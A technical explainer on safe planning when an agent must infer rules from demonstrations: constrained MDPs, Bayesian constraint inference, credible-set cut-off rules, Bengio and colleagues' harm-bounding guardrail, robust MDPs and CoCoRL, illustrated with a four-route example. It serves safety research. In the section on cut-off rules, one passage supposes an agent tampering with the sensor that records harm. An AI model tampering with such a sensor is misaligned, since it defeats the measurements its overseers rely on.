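# Satisfying every plausible constraint: worst-case planning over a credible set of inferred constraints

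## From observed behaviour to a set of constraints that must all hold

Worst-case planning over a credible set of constraints is a cautious way for an artificial agent, such as a robot, to act when its designers cannot tell it exactly which rules apply. The agent observes people who know the rules, or collects their feedback, and infers which rules would explain what they did. Usually several candidates remain plausible, and the agent accepts only plans that satisfy all of them.

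The approach draws on constrained reinforcement learning and its inverse. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible while keeping some measured harm or expense under a limit. The inverse infers the limits from behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses highway merging to show why the inverse is useful. The safe gap between two cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, and drivers keep to it without being able to write it down.

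### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s, a), a distribution μ over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. If the action probabilities π(a | s) depend only on the current state, the policy is stationary. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

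J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

A constrained MDP adds one or more constraints, each consisting of a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d, the most expected cost the constraint allows. A policy satisfies the constraint if

J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when the budget d equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, and soft when the budget is higher. A soft constraint limits the average cost across episodes, so some episodes may cost far more than d if others cost less.

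Planners rarely work on π directly. They work on its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

(Many authors multiply this by 1 − γ, so that over an infinite horizon the entries add up to one.) Exchanging the order of the sums in J_r and J_c gives

J_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) r(s, a)  and  J_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) c(s, a)

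so reward and cost are both linear in ρ. They are not linear in the policy. If a prize lies behind two doors in a row, and the policy opens each with probability p, the expected prize grows with p².

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The entries must be non-negative, and the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)  for every state s′

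These conditions are linear too, and they are sufficient. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives a stationary policy with exactly that occupancy measure. Planning in an MDP is therefore a linear program, and a budget adds one linear inequality to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this point to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on constrained MDPs.

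In a small example, an agent at a junction picks one of four routes, A, B, C or D, which give rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 3. Then the episode ends. The occupancy measure is the four route probabilities x_A, x_B, x_C and x_D, which add up to 1, and the expected reward is 10x_A + 8x_B + 6x_C + 3x_D. If route A is forbidden, the cost is the probability of using it. A hard budget of 0 then means x_A = 0, and a soft budget of 0.2 means x_A ≤ 0.2.

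### Inferring a constraint from behaviour

Suppose the agent does not know whether any route is forbidden, but can watch a traveller who does. If the traveller keeps taking route B for a reward of 8 when route A offers 10, the traveller is passing up reward. The more reward the traveller passes up, the more likely it is that A is forbidden.

This reasoning works only if the rewards are known. If they aren't, the traveller might simply dislike route A, and many combinations of tastes and rules would fit the same trips. Liu and colleagues explain that most work in the field assumes known rewards for this reason. They also show why the difference between a rule and a dislike can matter. In their example, a demonstrator always takes a detour with reward 9 instead of a direct path with reward 10, which runs through a particular state. Either a ban on that state or a penalty slightly above 1 for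 entering it would explain the choice. In a new setting where the detour's reward is a little lower, so that the gap exceeds the penalty, an agent that learned the penalty takes the direct path, while one that learned the ban still takes the detour.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea of passed-up reward into a likelihood. They assume a demonstrator who is good at earning reward but not perfect, and who follows a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to e^{βR(ξ)}. Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and β measures how closely the demonstrator sticks to maximising it. A constraint h deletes every trajectory that breaks it, and the probabilities of the rest go up to fill the gap. For N independent demonstrations,

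P(data | h) = Π_ξ e^{βR(ξ)} / Z(h)^N  if no demonstration breaks h, and 0 otherwise

where the product runs over the demonstrations and Z(h) is the sum of e^{βR(ξ)} over all trajectories that h permits. The numerator is the same for every constraint that survives, so only Z(h) separates them. It is smallest for the constraint that deletes the most tempting trajectories without deleting any that the demonstrator actually used. (The formula is exact only when actions have certain outcomes. Later methods extend it to chancy ones.)

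With β = 0.5 and nothing forbidden, the traveller at the junction would choose A with probability 0.65, B with 0.24, C with 0.09 and D with 0.02. One observed trip by B therefore has likelihood 0.24 in this case. The likelihood rises to 0.69 if A is forbidden, because B is then the best route left. It is 0.26 if C is forbidden, barely above 0.24 if D is forbidden, and zero if B is forbidden.

Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data:

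P(h | data) = P(data | h) P(h) / Σ_{h′} P(data | h′) P(h′)

Starting from equal prior probabilities, one trip by B raises "A is forbidden" from 0.20 to 0.48. Three such trips raise it to 0.88.

Hardly anyone would take route D even if it were allowed, so its absence from the record is almost no evidence that it is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry found the same effect in a simulated nine-by-nine grid. Their algorithm recovered several hidden constraints but missed a ban on one diagonal move, because an agent heading for the goal in that grid would almost never have made the move anyway, though an agent with a different goal might well want to.

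Their algorithm also returns a single answer. It adds constraints greedily, one at a time, until the fit to the demonstrations stops improving enough. When they applied it to 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three patches of floor as forbidden. A planner cannot tell from a single estimate which constraints are well supported and which are spurious. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore kept the whole posterior over constraints, and listed robust planning as one of its uses.

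Keeping the whole posterior exposes an awkward property of the 2019 likelihood. Adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks never increases Z, so it never lowers the likelihood. With equal priors, every alternative to "nothing is forbidden" therefore has a posterior probability that is either zero or at least as high. No amount of ordinary, unconstrained-looking behaviour can make "nothing is forbidden" the single most probable hypothesis unless every alternative is ruled out.

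The solution is to let demonstrators break rules but incur a penalty. Papadimitriou and colleagues infer this penalty along with the constraint, so a violation makes a hypothesis less likely without eliminating it. Suppose the traveller makes 25 trips: 13 by A, 5 by B, 4 by C and 3 by D. Suppose also that β is still 0.5 and that using a forbidden route reduces the traveller's reward by 2.5 units. If nothing were forbidden, we would expect about 16 trips by A, slightly more than the 13 observed. The posterior probability is about 0.55 that nothing is forbidden, 0.30 that A is forbidden, 0.12 for B, and 0.02 each for C and D.

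Constraints can also be inferred from people's preferences between trajectories. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask people to sort trajectories into groups from good to very bad. The probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another rises with the difference in their average reward, after subtracting a penalty for each violation. This takes less computation than learning from demonstrations, because scoring a new hypothesis no longer requires solving for a new policy. It also separates grave violations from minor ones. Whatever the data, the posterior depends on the assumptions of the model behind it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, note that existing methods typically assume all demonstrators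 want the same thing, and try to relax that assumption.

### Four routes and five hypotheses

The running example uses round numbers that follow the same general pattern as those from the 25 trips. A constraint hypothesis is one candidate for the true constraint, given by a cost function and a budget. The example has five hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 0.20. The last two columns give the highest expected reward the agent could earn if it knew the hypothesis was true.

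| Hypothesis | Content | Posterior | Cost of a policy | Best reward, budget 0 | Best reward, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | nothing is forbidden | 0.55 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| HA | A is forbidden | 0.30 | x_A | 8 | 8.4 |
| HB | B is forbidden | 0.10 | x_B | 10 | 10 |
| HC | C is forbidden | 0.04 | x_C | 10 | 10 |
| HD | D is forbidden | 0.01 | x_D | 10 | 10 |

Only HA would change what a fully informed agent does. Under any of the other four, the agent would take route A every time. The 8.4 comes from using A on a fifth of trips and B on the rest.

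### The planning problem

Let K be the credible set, the hypotheses the agent decides to keep. Its size, which depends on a cut-off the designer must choose, is a separate decision. For each hypothesis h in K, let J_h(π) be the expected cost of policy π under that hypothesis's cost function, and d_h its budget. The agent solves

maximise J_r(π)  subject to  J_h(π) ≤ d_h for every h in K

The list of constraints is equivalent to a single worst-case constraint, which requires the largest value of J_h(π) − d_h over the set to be at most zero. Once the set is fixed, the posterior probabilities no longer matter. If HA and HB are both in K, the agent must satisfy both, even though one is three times as probable as the other.

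This is a robust constrained MDP, meaning a constrained MDP whose constraints must hold for every member of a given set. In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) formulated it for a known cost function and budget but unknown transition probabilities, so the agent must keep the worst-case cost within budget over a set of possible transition models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses the same form with several constraints. In the problem above, the dynamics are known and the agent must infer the constraint. This makes the computation much easier than it is with uncertain dynamics, because each hypothesis adds one more linear inequality in the same occupancy measure.

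The policy satisfies every constraint in K, so it satisfies the true constraint if that constraint is in K. If K holds 85 per cent of the posterior mass and the posterior is sound, the probability of staying within budget is therefore at least 85 per cent. With a soft budget, "staying within budget" refers to the average over episodes.

Suppose the agent keeps H0 and HA, which together have probability 0.85, and applies the hard budget. It can't use route A, so it takes B every time and earns 8. If HA is true, this is the best it could have done. If H0 is true, which is more likely, it gives up 2 units of reward on every trip to obey a constraint that doesn't exist. This loss is the method's conservatism, and nothing in the formulation limits it. If HC or HD is true, the agent is safe by luck, since it uses neither route, so the actual probability of safety is 0.90. HB has the remaining 0.10,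 and if it is true, the agent uses the forbidden route on every trip. Adding HB to the set would prevent this but reduce the reward further. The agent can't keep adding hypotheses, because with all five in the set, every route is forbidden under one of them and no policy qualifies.

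## Choosing the credible set

The cut-off for the credible set K determines how much reward the agent gives up. In the four-route example, suppose the agent adds hypotheses one at a time, the most probable first:

| Hypotheses kept | Posterior mass | Route, budget 0 | Reward, budget 0 | Reward, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 0.55 | A | 10 | 10 |
| H0, HA | 0.85 | B | 8 | 8.4 |
| H0, HA, HB | 0.95 | C | 6 | 7.2 |
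| H0, HA, HB, HC | 0.99 | D | 3 | 6 |
| all five | 1.00 | none | none | none |

As the set grows, each additional point of probability mass requires giving up more reward. With the hard budget, raising the mass from 0.55 to 0.85 reduces reward by 2 units, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces reward by 3. A budget of 0.2 makes these losses smaller because the agent can spread its trips over several suspect routes. The full set is still infeasible, since four routes limited to a fifth of the trips each can cover only 80 per cent of them.

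The mass also rises in coarse steps. No set built in this order has a mass between 0.85 and 0.95, so a designer who asks for 86 per cent has to plan for the 95 per cent set.

### A cut-off on total mass

The obvious rule is to pick a target mass, such as 90 per cent, and add hypotheses in descending order of posterior probability until their total reaches the target. The resulting highest-posterior set guarantees Bayesian coverage, meaning that, given the data, the true hypothesis is in the set with at least the target probability. In the example, H0 and HA total only 0.85, so a 90 per cent target also requires HB, and the agent takes route C for a reward of 6.

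Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built an idealised agent on this total-mass rule. The agent has a posterior over models of its whole environment. It adds models to its set from most to least probable until their total mass exceeds a target q, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models. It can also ask a mentor to choose an action.

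The safety proof for this agent, which isn't given a list of disasters to avoid, relies on a pessimistic version of the true model. The two models are identical except that in the pessimistic one, the reward is zero forever once some event E has happened. Until E happens, both predict the data equally well, so the data can't lower the pessimistic model's probability relative to the true model's. While the pessimistic model is in the credible set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. The four-route agent has no such fallback when its credible set rules out every route.

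Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent avoids ever being the first to cause E with probability at least

1 − (1 − q) / w

where w is the twin's prior probability. If w is 0.01, a target of q = 0.95 gives a bound below zero, which is no guarantee at all. A 95 per cent guarantee needs q = 0.9995. The target mass and the safety level differ so much because this bound is not an average over the models the agent considers possible. It holds in the true environment, whichever model that is.

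They also proved that, in the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. This suggests that pessimism need not make an agent ineffective, although the proofs don't establish how long this takes, and the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models.

### A cut-off on each hypothesis

Another rule compares each hypothesis with its own prior. The designer chooses a small failure probability δ, and the agent keeps h as long as

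P(h | data) > δ P(h)

With δ = 0.1, the agent drops a hypothesis only when the data have reduced its probability to a tenth of its initial value. With probability at least 1 − δ, this ratio rule never drops the true hypothesis, however long the agent watches.

The proof is short. Let h* be the true hypothesis, let D_t be the first t demonstrations, and define

R_t = P(h*) / P(h* | D_t)

This ratio starts at 1 and rises when the data count against the truth. When a new demonstration z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of h* by P(z | h*) / P(z | D_t), where P(z | D_t) = Σ_h P(h | D_t) P(z | h) is the agent's own forecast of z. The ratio therefore changes by the inverse factor:

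R_{t+1} = R_t · P(z | D_t) / P(z | h*)

The demonstrations really come from h*, so the expected value of the next ratio is

E[ R_{t+1} | D_t ] = Σ_z P(z | h*) · R_t · P(z | D_t) / P(z | h*) = R_t Σ_z P(z | D_t) ≤ R_t

where the sums run over the demonstrations that are possible under h*. The ratio is never negative, and its expected value never rises. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a quantity, starting at 1, reaches 1/δ at any time with probability at most δ.

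*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains Ville's inequality with a share price. Suppose an investor buys a share for 1 and sells it if the price reaches 1/δ. If the probability of reaching 1/δ were greater than δ, the investor would make money on average, which is impossible when the expected price never rises. The ratio P(h*)/P(h* | D_t) behaves like this price, so with probability at least 1 − δ it always stays below 1/δ, and P(h* | D_t) therefore stays above δ P(h*).

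The argument holds even if the demonstrations are not independent, as long as each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the next demonstration given the earlier ones. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, used the ratio rule to count coloured balls in an urn. With 650 green balls and 350 red, the 95 per cent ranges for the two colours stopped overlapping after 61 draws in one run. The experimenter could have stopped at any draw without weakening the guarantee. A robot that updates its credible set after each demonstration needs the same protection, because a set with a 90 per cent chance of being right on any one day may be less likely to be right every day.

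The constant δ can't be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that differ only in their predictions for the first observation. The true theory gives a particular outcome probability δ, while the false one makes it certain. If that outcome occurs, which happens with probability δ, and the true theory had a small prior, its posterior drops to slightly more than δ times that prior and stays there. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) likewise describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice.

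### What the two rules cost

In the four-route example every prior is 0.20, so with δ = 0.1 the cut-off is a posterior of 0.02. HC, at 0.04, stays in the set and only HD drops out, so the agent has to take route D for a reward of 3. The 90 per cent highest-posterior set also drops HC, which allows a reward of 6. The two rules give different 90 per cent guarantees.

Bayesian coverage is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by their probability, so an agent can achieve the required coverage while missing some hypotheses every time. Suppose the designers give an unusual constraint a prior probability of 0.01. A 90 per cent total-mass rule can leave it out before the agent has seen anything, and if that constraint is the true one, the agent starts out with no protection. The ratio rule keeps the constraint until its posterior probability falls to 0.001.

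The choice of guarantee should depend on where the prior comes from. If a company sends robots to many households and knows how common each house rule is, a guarantee that averages over households may be what it needs. If the prior is a guess, that average is over an imaginary population. The ratio rule works with any prior that the designer fixes before seeing the data, as long as it gives the truth some weight, but a bad prior makes the set larger. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior for anyone who has no idea of the answer.

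The ratio rule also has Bayesian coverage. Every hypothesis it drops has a posterior of at most δ times its prior, and the priors add up to at most 1, so the dropped hypotheses together hold at most δ of the posterior. The kept set holds at least 1 − δ, and often much more (0.99 in the example). For this reason, *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating 1 − δ as the set's actual posterior mass.

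A designer can get the stronger guarantee from a total-mass rule by raising the target. If the mass left out is always less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, the rule drops that hypothesis only when the ratio rule would too. With priors of 0.20 and δ = 0.1, this means a target of 98 per cent. The highest-posterior set then includes HC, and the reward is again 3.

The present evidence limits how safe the four-route agent can be in this sense. If δ is below 0.05, HD also stays in the credible set and no route is left. To use a lower δ and still have a route, the agent must watch more trips or get help.

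The ratio rule's cut-off also depends on the number of hypotheses, and is δ/m when there are m equally probable ones. A planner that considers every combination of 20 possible forbidden places has about a million hypotheses, so with δ = 0.1 it can discard a hypothesis only when its posterior falls to about one in ten million. Kirschner and colleagues give a cruder test that avoids computing the posterior. It discards a hypothesis when its likelihood is less than δ/m times the highest likelihood. For the five route hypotheses, δ/m is 1/50. HD's likelihood is 1/55 of H0's, so the cruder test discards it too.

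If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation the demonstrator faces, the demonstrations can't rule out one in favour of the other, and their relative probability stays at its prior value. Bengio and colleagues point out that this can be useful. One hypothesis might define harm by what actually happens, and another by what a sensor records. The two agree until somebody tampers with the sensor. A cautious enough agent keeps both hypotheses until then, so it can refuse to tamper with the sensor if the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

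### Bounding harm over the plausible hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues use a third cut-off to decide whether an agent may take an action. They rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis never leaves the set. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the highest probability of harm under any kept hypothesis. A guardrail can block every action for which this highest probability exceeds some limit. For the four routes, setting α just under 0.02 keeps the same four hypotheses as the ratio rule.

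A test of the guardrail used a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depends on how many of them match a hidden pattern. If a single reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the machines with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent starts by treating 1,024 possible patterns as equally probable and updates its beliefs over up to 25 pulls.

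Over 10,000 episodes, a small α gave a large set, so the guardrail blocked almost everything and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as a much simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

For a 90 per cent guarantee in this game, the theory requires α to be below about 0.0001. In practice, at larger values of α, the worst-case estimate stayed above the true probability of harm far more often than the theory guarantees. This good overall record came from the safer actions, so it is a poor reason to relax the cut-off. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. A designer who tunes the cut-off by trial and error should therefore check the dangerous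 actions separately.

### Less than a credible set can be enough

All these rules aim to keep the true hypothesis in the set. The designer usually wants something weaker, which is that the policy the agent ends up with satisfies the true constraint. The probability of that is the total posterior of the hypotheses the policy satisfies:

P(π is safe | data) = Σ P(h | data), over all h with J_h(π) ≤ d_h

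With the hard budget, each route breaks exactly one hypothesis:

| Route | Hypothesis it violates | Probability of safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | HA | 0.70 | 10 |
| B | HB | 0.90 | 8 |
| C | HC | 0.96 | 6 |
| D | HD | 0.99 | 3 |

A credible set with mass 0.90 is enough for a 90 per cent chance of safety, but it need not be the highest-posterior set. The highest-posterior set forces the agent onto route C for a reward of 6, but route B also meets the target and earns 8. The set containing H0, HA, HC and HD permits route B, and its mass is exactly 0.90.

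This set is less conservative than the highest-posterior set, even though it has four hypotheses and the other has three. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) notes that many sets can reach the same posterior level and looks for a minimal one to avoid excessive conservatism. A small set is a sensible default when nothing is known about the decision, but if the agent has a particular reward to earn, the set should be judged by the policies it rules out. HC and HD add little mass, but keeping them doesn't reduce the agent's reward because it wasn't going to use the routes they rule out.

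The ideal procedure would skip the set and look for the policy with the highest reward among those that are safe with probability 0.90. This is easy with five hypotheses but quickly becomes hard in larger problems, because the planner is in effect choosing which hypotheses the policy may be unsafe under. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, study a closely related problem, in which the dynamics are uncertain and the agent seeks the highest return it can guarantee with a given posterior probability. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and they approximate it with worst-case planning over a set.

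One reason to hesitate before dropping HB is that it's the third most probable hypothesis, and the agent drops it only because doing so increases its reward. The ratio rule would have kept HB, so that rule's guarantee no longer applies. Route B also has no safety margin. If the probability of HB should have been 0.12, route B is only 88 per cent safe, while route C would still be safe if HC were twice as probable as the agent thinks. Choosing the set to suit the decision therefore relies more on the posterior being accurate, and posteriors are often overconfident.

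### Many uncertain cost weights

The gap between what a credible set provides and what a policy needs grows with the number of uncertain quantities. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of n features, such as speed, noise and time spent near people, and the agent is unsure of the weights w. Let f(π) be the vector of expected discounted features under policy π. The expected cost is then w · f(π). Suppose also that the posterior over the weights is Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix V. For any one policy, the expected cost has a normal distribution with mean m · f(π) and standard deviation

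σ(π) = √( f(π)ᵀ V f(π) )

A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time. The policy is therefore within budget with probability 0.95 if

m · f(π) + 1.645 σ(π) ≤ d

The highest-posterior set is an ellipsoid around m, made up of all weights with (w − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (w − m) ≤ r². The highest expected cost over this ellipsoid is m · f(π) + r σ(π), so requiring the policy to satisfy every weight vector in it gives the same condition with r in place of 1.645. The radius has to be large enough for the ellipsoid to hold 95 per cent of the posterior in all n dimensions:

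| Number of weights | Radius of the 95% ellipsoid | Multiplier one policy needs | Posterior mass within radius 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.645 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 1.645 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 1.645 | practically 0 |

A policy with a mean cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has about a one in 3.5 million chance of exceeding a budget of 10. With 10 uncertain weights, its worst-case cost over the ellipsoid is 9.28, so the agent accepts it, but with 100 weights the worst case rises to 16.15 and the agent rejects it.

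The ellipsoid is so large because it protects against errors in every direction at once, whereas a policy is affected only by errors in the direction that raises its own cost. The value 1.645 is large enough even when the agent picks the policy after seeing the data. Once the data are in, the policy is fixed and only the weights are uncertain, so the 5 per cent figure holds for whichever policy the agent picks.

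The last column shows how little of the posterior the set has to contain. With 10 weights, an ellipsoid of radius 1.645 contains barely more than 1 per cent of the posterior mass. That is far too little for a useful credible set, but any policy that stays within budget for every weight vector in the ellipsoid has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within budget under the true weights.

An agent that wants its set to contain the truth at all times needs an even larger ellipsoid. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, Kirschner and colleagues show that the ratio rule's radius grows with the information gained from the data. If the posterior standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's in every direction, the radius for δ = 0.05 is about 3.9 with 2 weights and 7.2 with 10. These figures exclude a further allowance for weights far from the prior mean. The growth can be small when the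 data are informative in only a few directions.

### The same problem with uncertain dynamics

Petrik and Russell made this argument for robust MDPs, in which the agent knows the rewards but is unsure of the transition probabilities. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) starts with a standard Bayesian construction. For each state-action pair, the agent centers a ball on the posterior mean of the transition probabilities and makes it just large enough to contain the required posterior mass. The balls together form the uncertainty set, and the worst case over this set gives a lower bound on the policy's return.

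They give two reasons why a credible set does more than the bound requires. First, it protects the estimate for every possible value function (an assignment of future reward to states), even one chosen with knowledge of the true dynamics. Second, it protects every policy, although the agent will use only one. For a single value function v, the agent needs only a cautious estimate of the expected next value p · v, where p is the vector of transition probabilities, and one suitably pessimistic p is enough to provide it.

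The difficulty is that the best uncertainty set depends on the value function, which in turn depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guessed value function and builds a set just large enough for it. It then solves the robust MDP, adds the resulting value function to its list, and repeats until the set is safe for the latest solution. The algorithm may never finish, in which case the agent can return to the ordinary credible sets. Petrik and Russell also cite work by Vishal Gupta on Bayesian sets that are not credible regions, but note that its setting differs too much for direct use in robust MDPs.

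Their simplest test had one state, one action and five possible next states with values from 1 to 5. They simulated 200 datasets of each size and asked for bounds that would hold 95 per cent of the time. The Bayesian credible sets never failed, and neither did sets based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that uses no prior, so both were more cautious than requested. RSVF's bounds were tighter and failed about 5 per cent of the time, as intended.

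In full MDPs, RSVF again gave tighter bounds than the credible sets, both on RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims upstream towards a reward, and on a model of managing a wild population. An earlier paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), reported a gain of almost a factor of two on a population model. But none of the robust methods failed in these tests, so even RSVF was still too cautious.

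Russel and Petrik blame this partly on the union bound. To be 95 per cent sure that all the balls contain the truth, the agent divides the 5 per cent failure probability among the state-action pairs. With 20 states and 2 actions there are 40 pairs, and each may fail only 0.125 per cent of the time. The worst case then assumes that every pair takes its worst value at the same time.

Bounding each error separately can make the agent much more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose the return depends on the sum of 40 independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so a 95 per cent bound on it needs an allowance of about 10.4. Bounding each error separately needs an allowance of 3.02 per error, or 121 in total, which is almost twelve times as large.

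Later work still required the set to be credible but changed its shape. Behzadian and colleagues proved that the loss from worst-case planning depends on what they call the set's span, which is how far it extends in the direction that affects the return. In one of their examples, an action leads to one of three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Two sets have about the same volume and each contains 80 per cent of the posterior probability, but one guarantees a return of −0.06 and the other 0.16. The second guarantees more because it is narrower in the direction that shifts probability towards the outcome worth −1.

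Their method solves the problem for the average dynamics, uses the resulting values to reshape each ball, and then resizes the ball until it is credible again. Across five test problems, reshaping the balls cut the gap between the guaranteed return and the return expected under the average dynamics by a factor of 2.8 on average. The benefit varied widely, with the gap falling from 0.77 to 0.12 of the expected return for a simulated pole-balancing task but only from 0.97 to 0.90 for inventory management. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, had found a still larger effect on RiverSwim, where the return guaranteed at 95 per cent confidence rose from 2,278 to 21,591.

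Behzadian and colleagues still build a separate set for each state-action pair, and they acknowledge that the union bound makes this impractical when there are many states and actions. An agent that is unsure only of its constraints can have the same problem if it puts a separate interval around the cost of each pair. It can avoid this by drawing complete cost functions and budgets from the posterior and counting how often a policy stays within budget, which lets errors in the individual costs cancel.

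## The strictest case: satisfying every constraint the demonstrations allow

A designer who doesn't trust any posterior can ignore the probabilities and keep every constraint that no demonstrator breaks. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, built Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) on this rule. The demonstrators must be safe, meaning that each one's expected cost is within every true budget. The algorithm doesn't need their goals as input, so it can learn from drivers with different destinations and tastes who all follow the same traffic rules.

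In the four-route example, no policy satisfied all five hypotheses. The agent had kept hypotheses that the traveller's trips violated, because its model allowed for occasional violations. CoCoRL discards any hypothesis that a demonstrator violates. The demonstrators' policies therefore satisfy all the remaining hypotheses, so the agent always has a policy it can follow, at least until the environment changes.

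### From demonstrations to linear constraints

CoCoRL assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of n features, so a constraint has the form w · f(π) ≤ d, where f(π) is the vector of the policy's expected discounted features, known as its feature expectations. When states and actions are finite, the occupancy measure can serve as f(π), and the assumption then rules out no cost function.

The algorithm has four steps:

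1. Compute or estimate the feature expectations f(π_1), …, f(π_k) of the k demonstrators.
2. Form their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages Σ_i λ_i f(π_i) with non-negative weights λ_i that add up to 1.
3. Find the hull's flat faces. Each face gives a linear inequality, and so a cost function and a budget.
4. Solve the constrained MDP that has these constraints and the agent's own reward.

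Suppose that costs at the junction depend only on how often a traveller uses routes A and B, so the two features are x_A and x_B. The agent watches three travellers. The first always takes C, the second splits trips evenly between A and C, and the third always takes B. Their feature expectations are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the triangle with these corners. Two of its sides give x_A ≥ 0 and x_B ≥ 0, which hold for every policy. The third gives

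2x_A + x_B ≤ 1

This could be a real rule, for example a noise limit on a junction where route A is twice as noisy as route B.

A policy that takes A on 20 per cent of trips, B on 40 per cent and C on 40 per cent has a cost of 0.8, so it lies inside the hull. A policy that splits its trips evenly between A and B has a cost of 1.5 and lies outside. With the usual rewards, the second policy earns 9, while the best policy inside the hull earns 8.

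The rejected policy may be safe. If the true rule is only that nobody may use A on more than half of their trips, the policy obeys it. But the three travellers' behaviour fits the noise limit just as well.

### Why the hull is safe and nothing larger is

The safety proof takes one line. If f(π) = Σ_i λ_i f(π_i), then for any true constraint with weights w and budget d,

w · f(π) = Σ_i λ_i w · f(π_i) ≤ Σ_i λ_i d = d

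because each demonstrator is within budget. An agent could achieve the same feature expectations with an episode-level mixture, which draws one demonstrator's policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. The proof doesn't require the demonstrators to be good at earning reward.

A policy outside the hull breaks the inequality for at least one face, and every demonstrator satisfies that inequality. The inequality is therefore a possible constraint that fits the demonstrations and makes the policy unsafe. The demonstrators could even be optimal under this constraint, since their rewards are unknown and they might be indifferent between all policies. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the hull is maximal, meaning that any larger set includes a policy that might be unsafe.

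The worst-case set is therefore exactly the hull, which contains the policies that satisfy every linear constraint the safe demonstrations allow. There are infinitely many such constraints, but it is enough to check the finite list given by the hull's faces.

Some policies outside the hull are certainly unsafe if the demonstrators are optimal. The second traveller splits trips between A and C, although always taking C is safe. If always taking A were safe too, a traveller who preferred one of the two routes would take it every time. So unless the traveller is indifferent between them, always taking A must break a rule. Lindner and colleagues generalise this argument to construct a set of provably unsafe policies. The even split between A and B is in neither the hull nor this unsafe set, and they suggest that an agent could use such undecided policies to choose what to ask about next.

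### Why a learned penalty can be unsafe

A simpler approach would be ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. The constraints would then appear as penalties in the reward. Lindner and colleagues show that this can fail, using an example with one state and two actions. Each action may be used at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them evenly at random. Any reward function that makes this policy optimal must value the two actions equally. But then always choosing the first action is also optimal, even though it uses that action twice as often as allowed.

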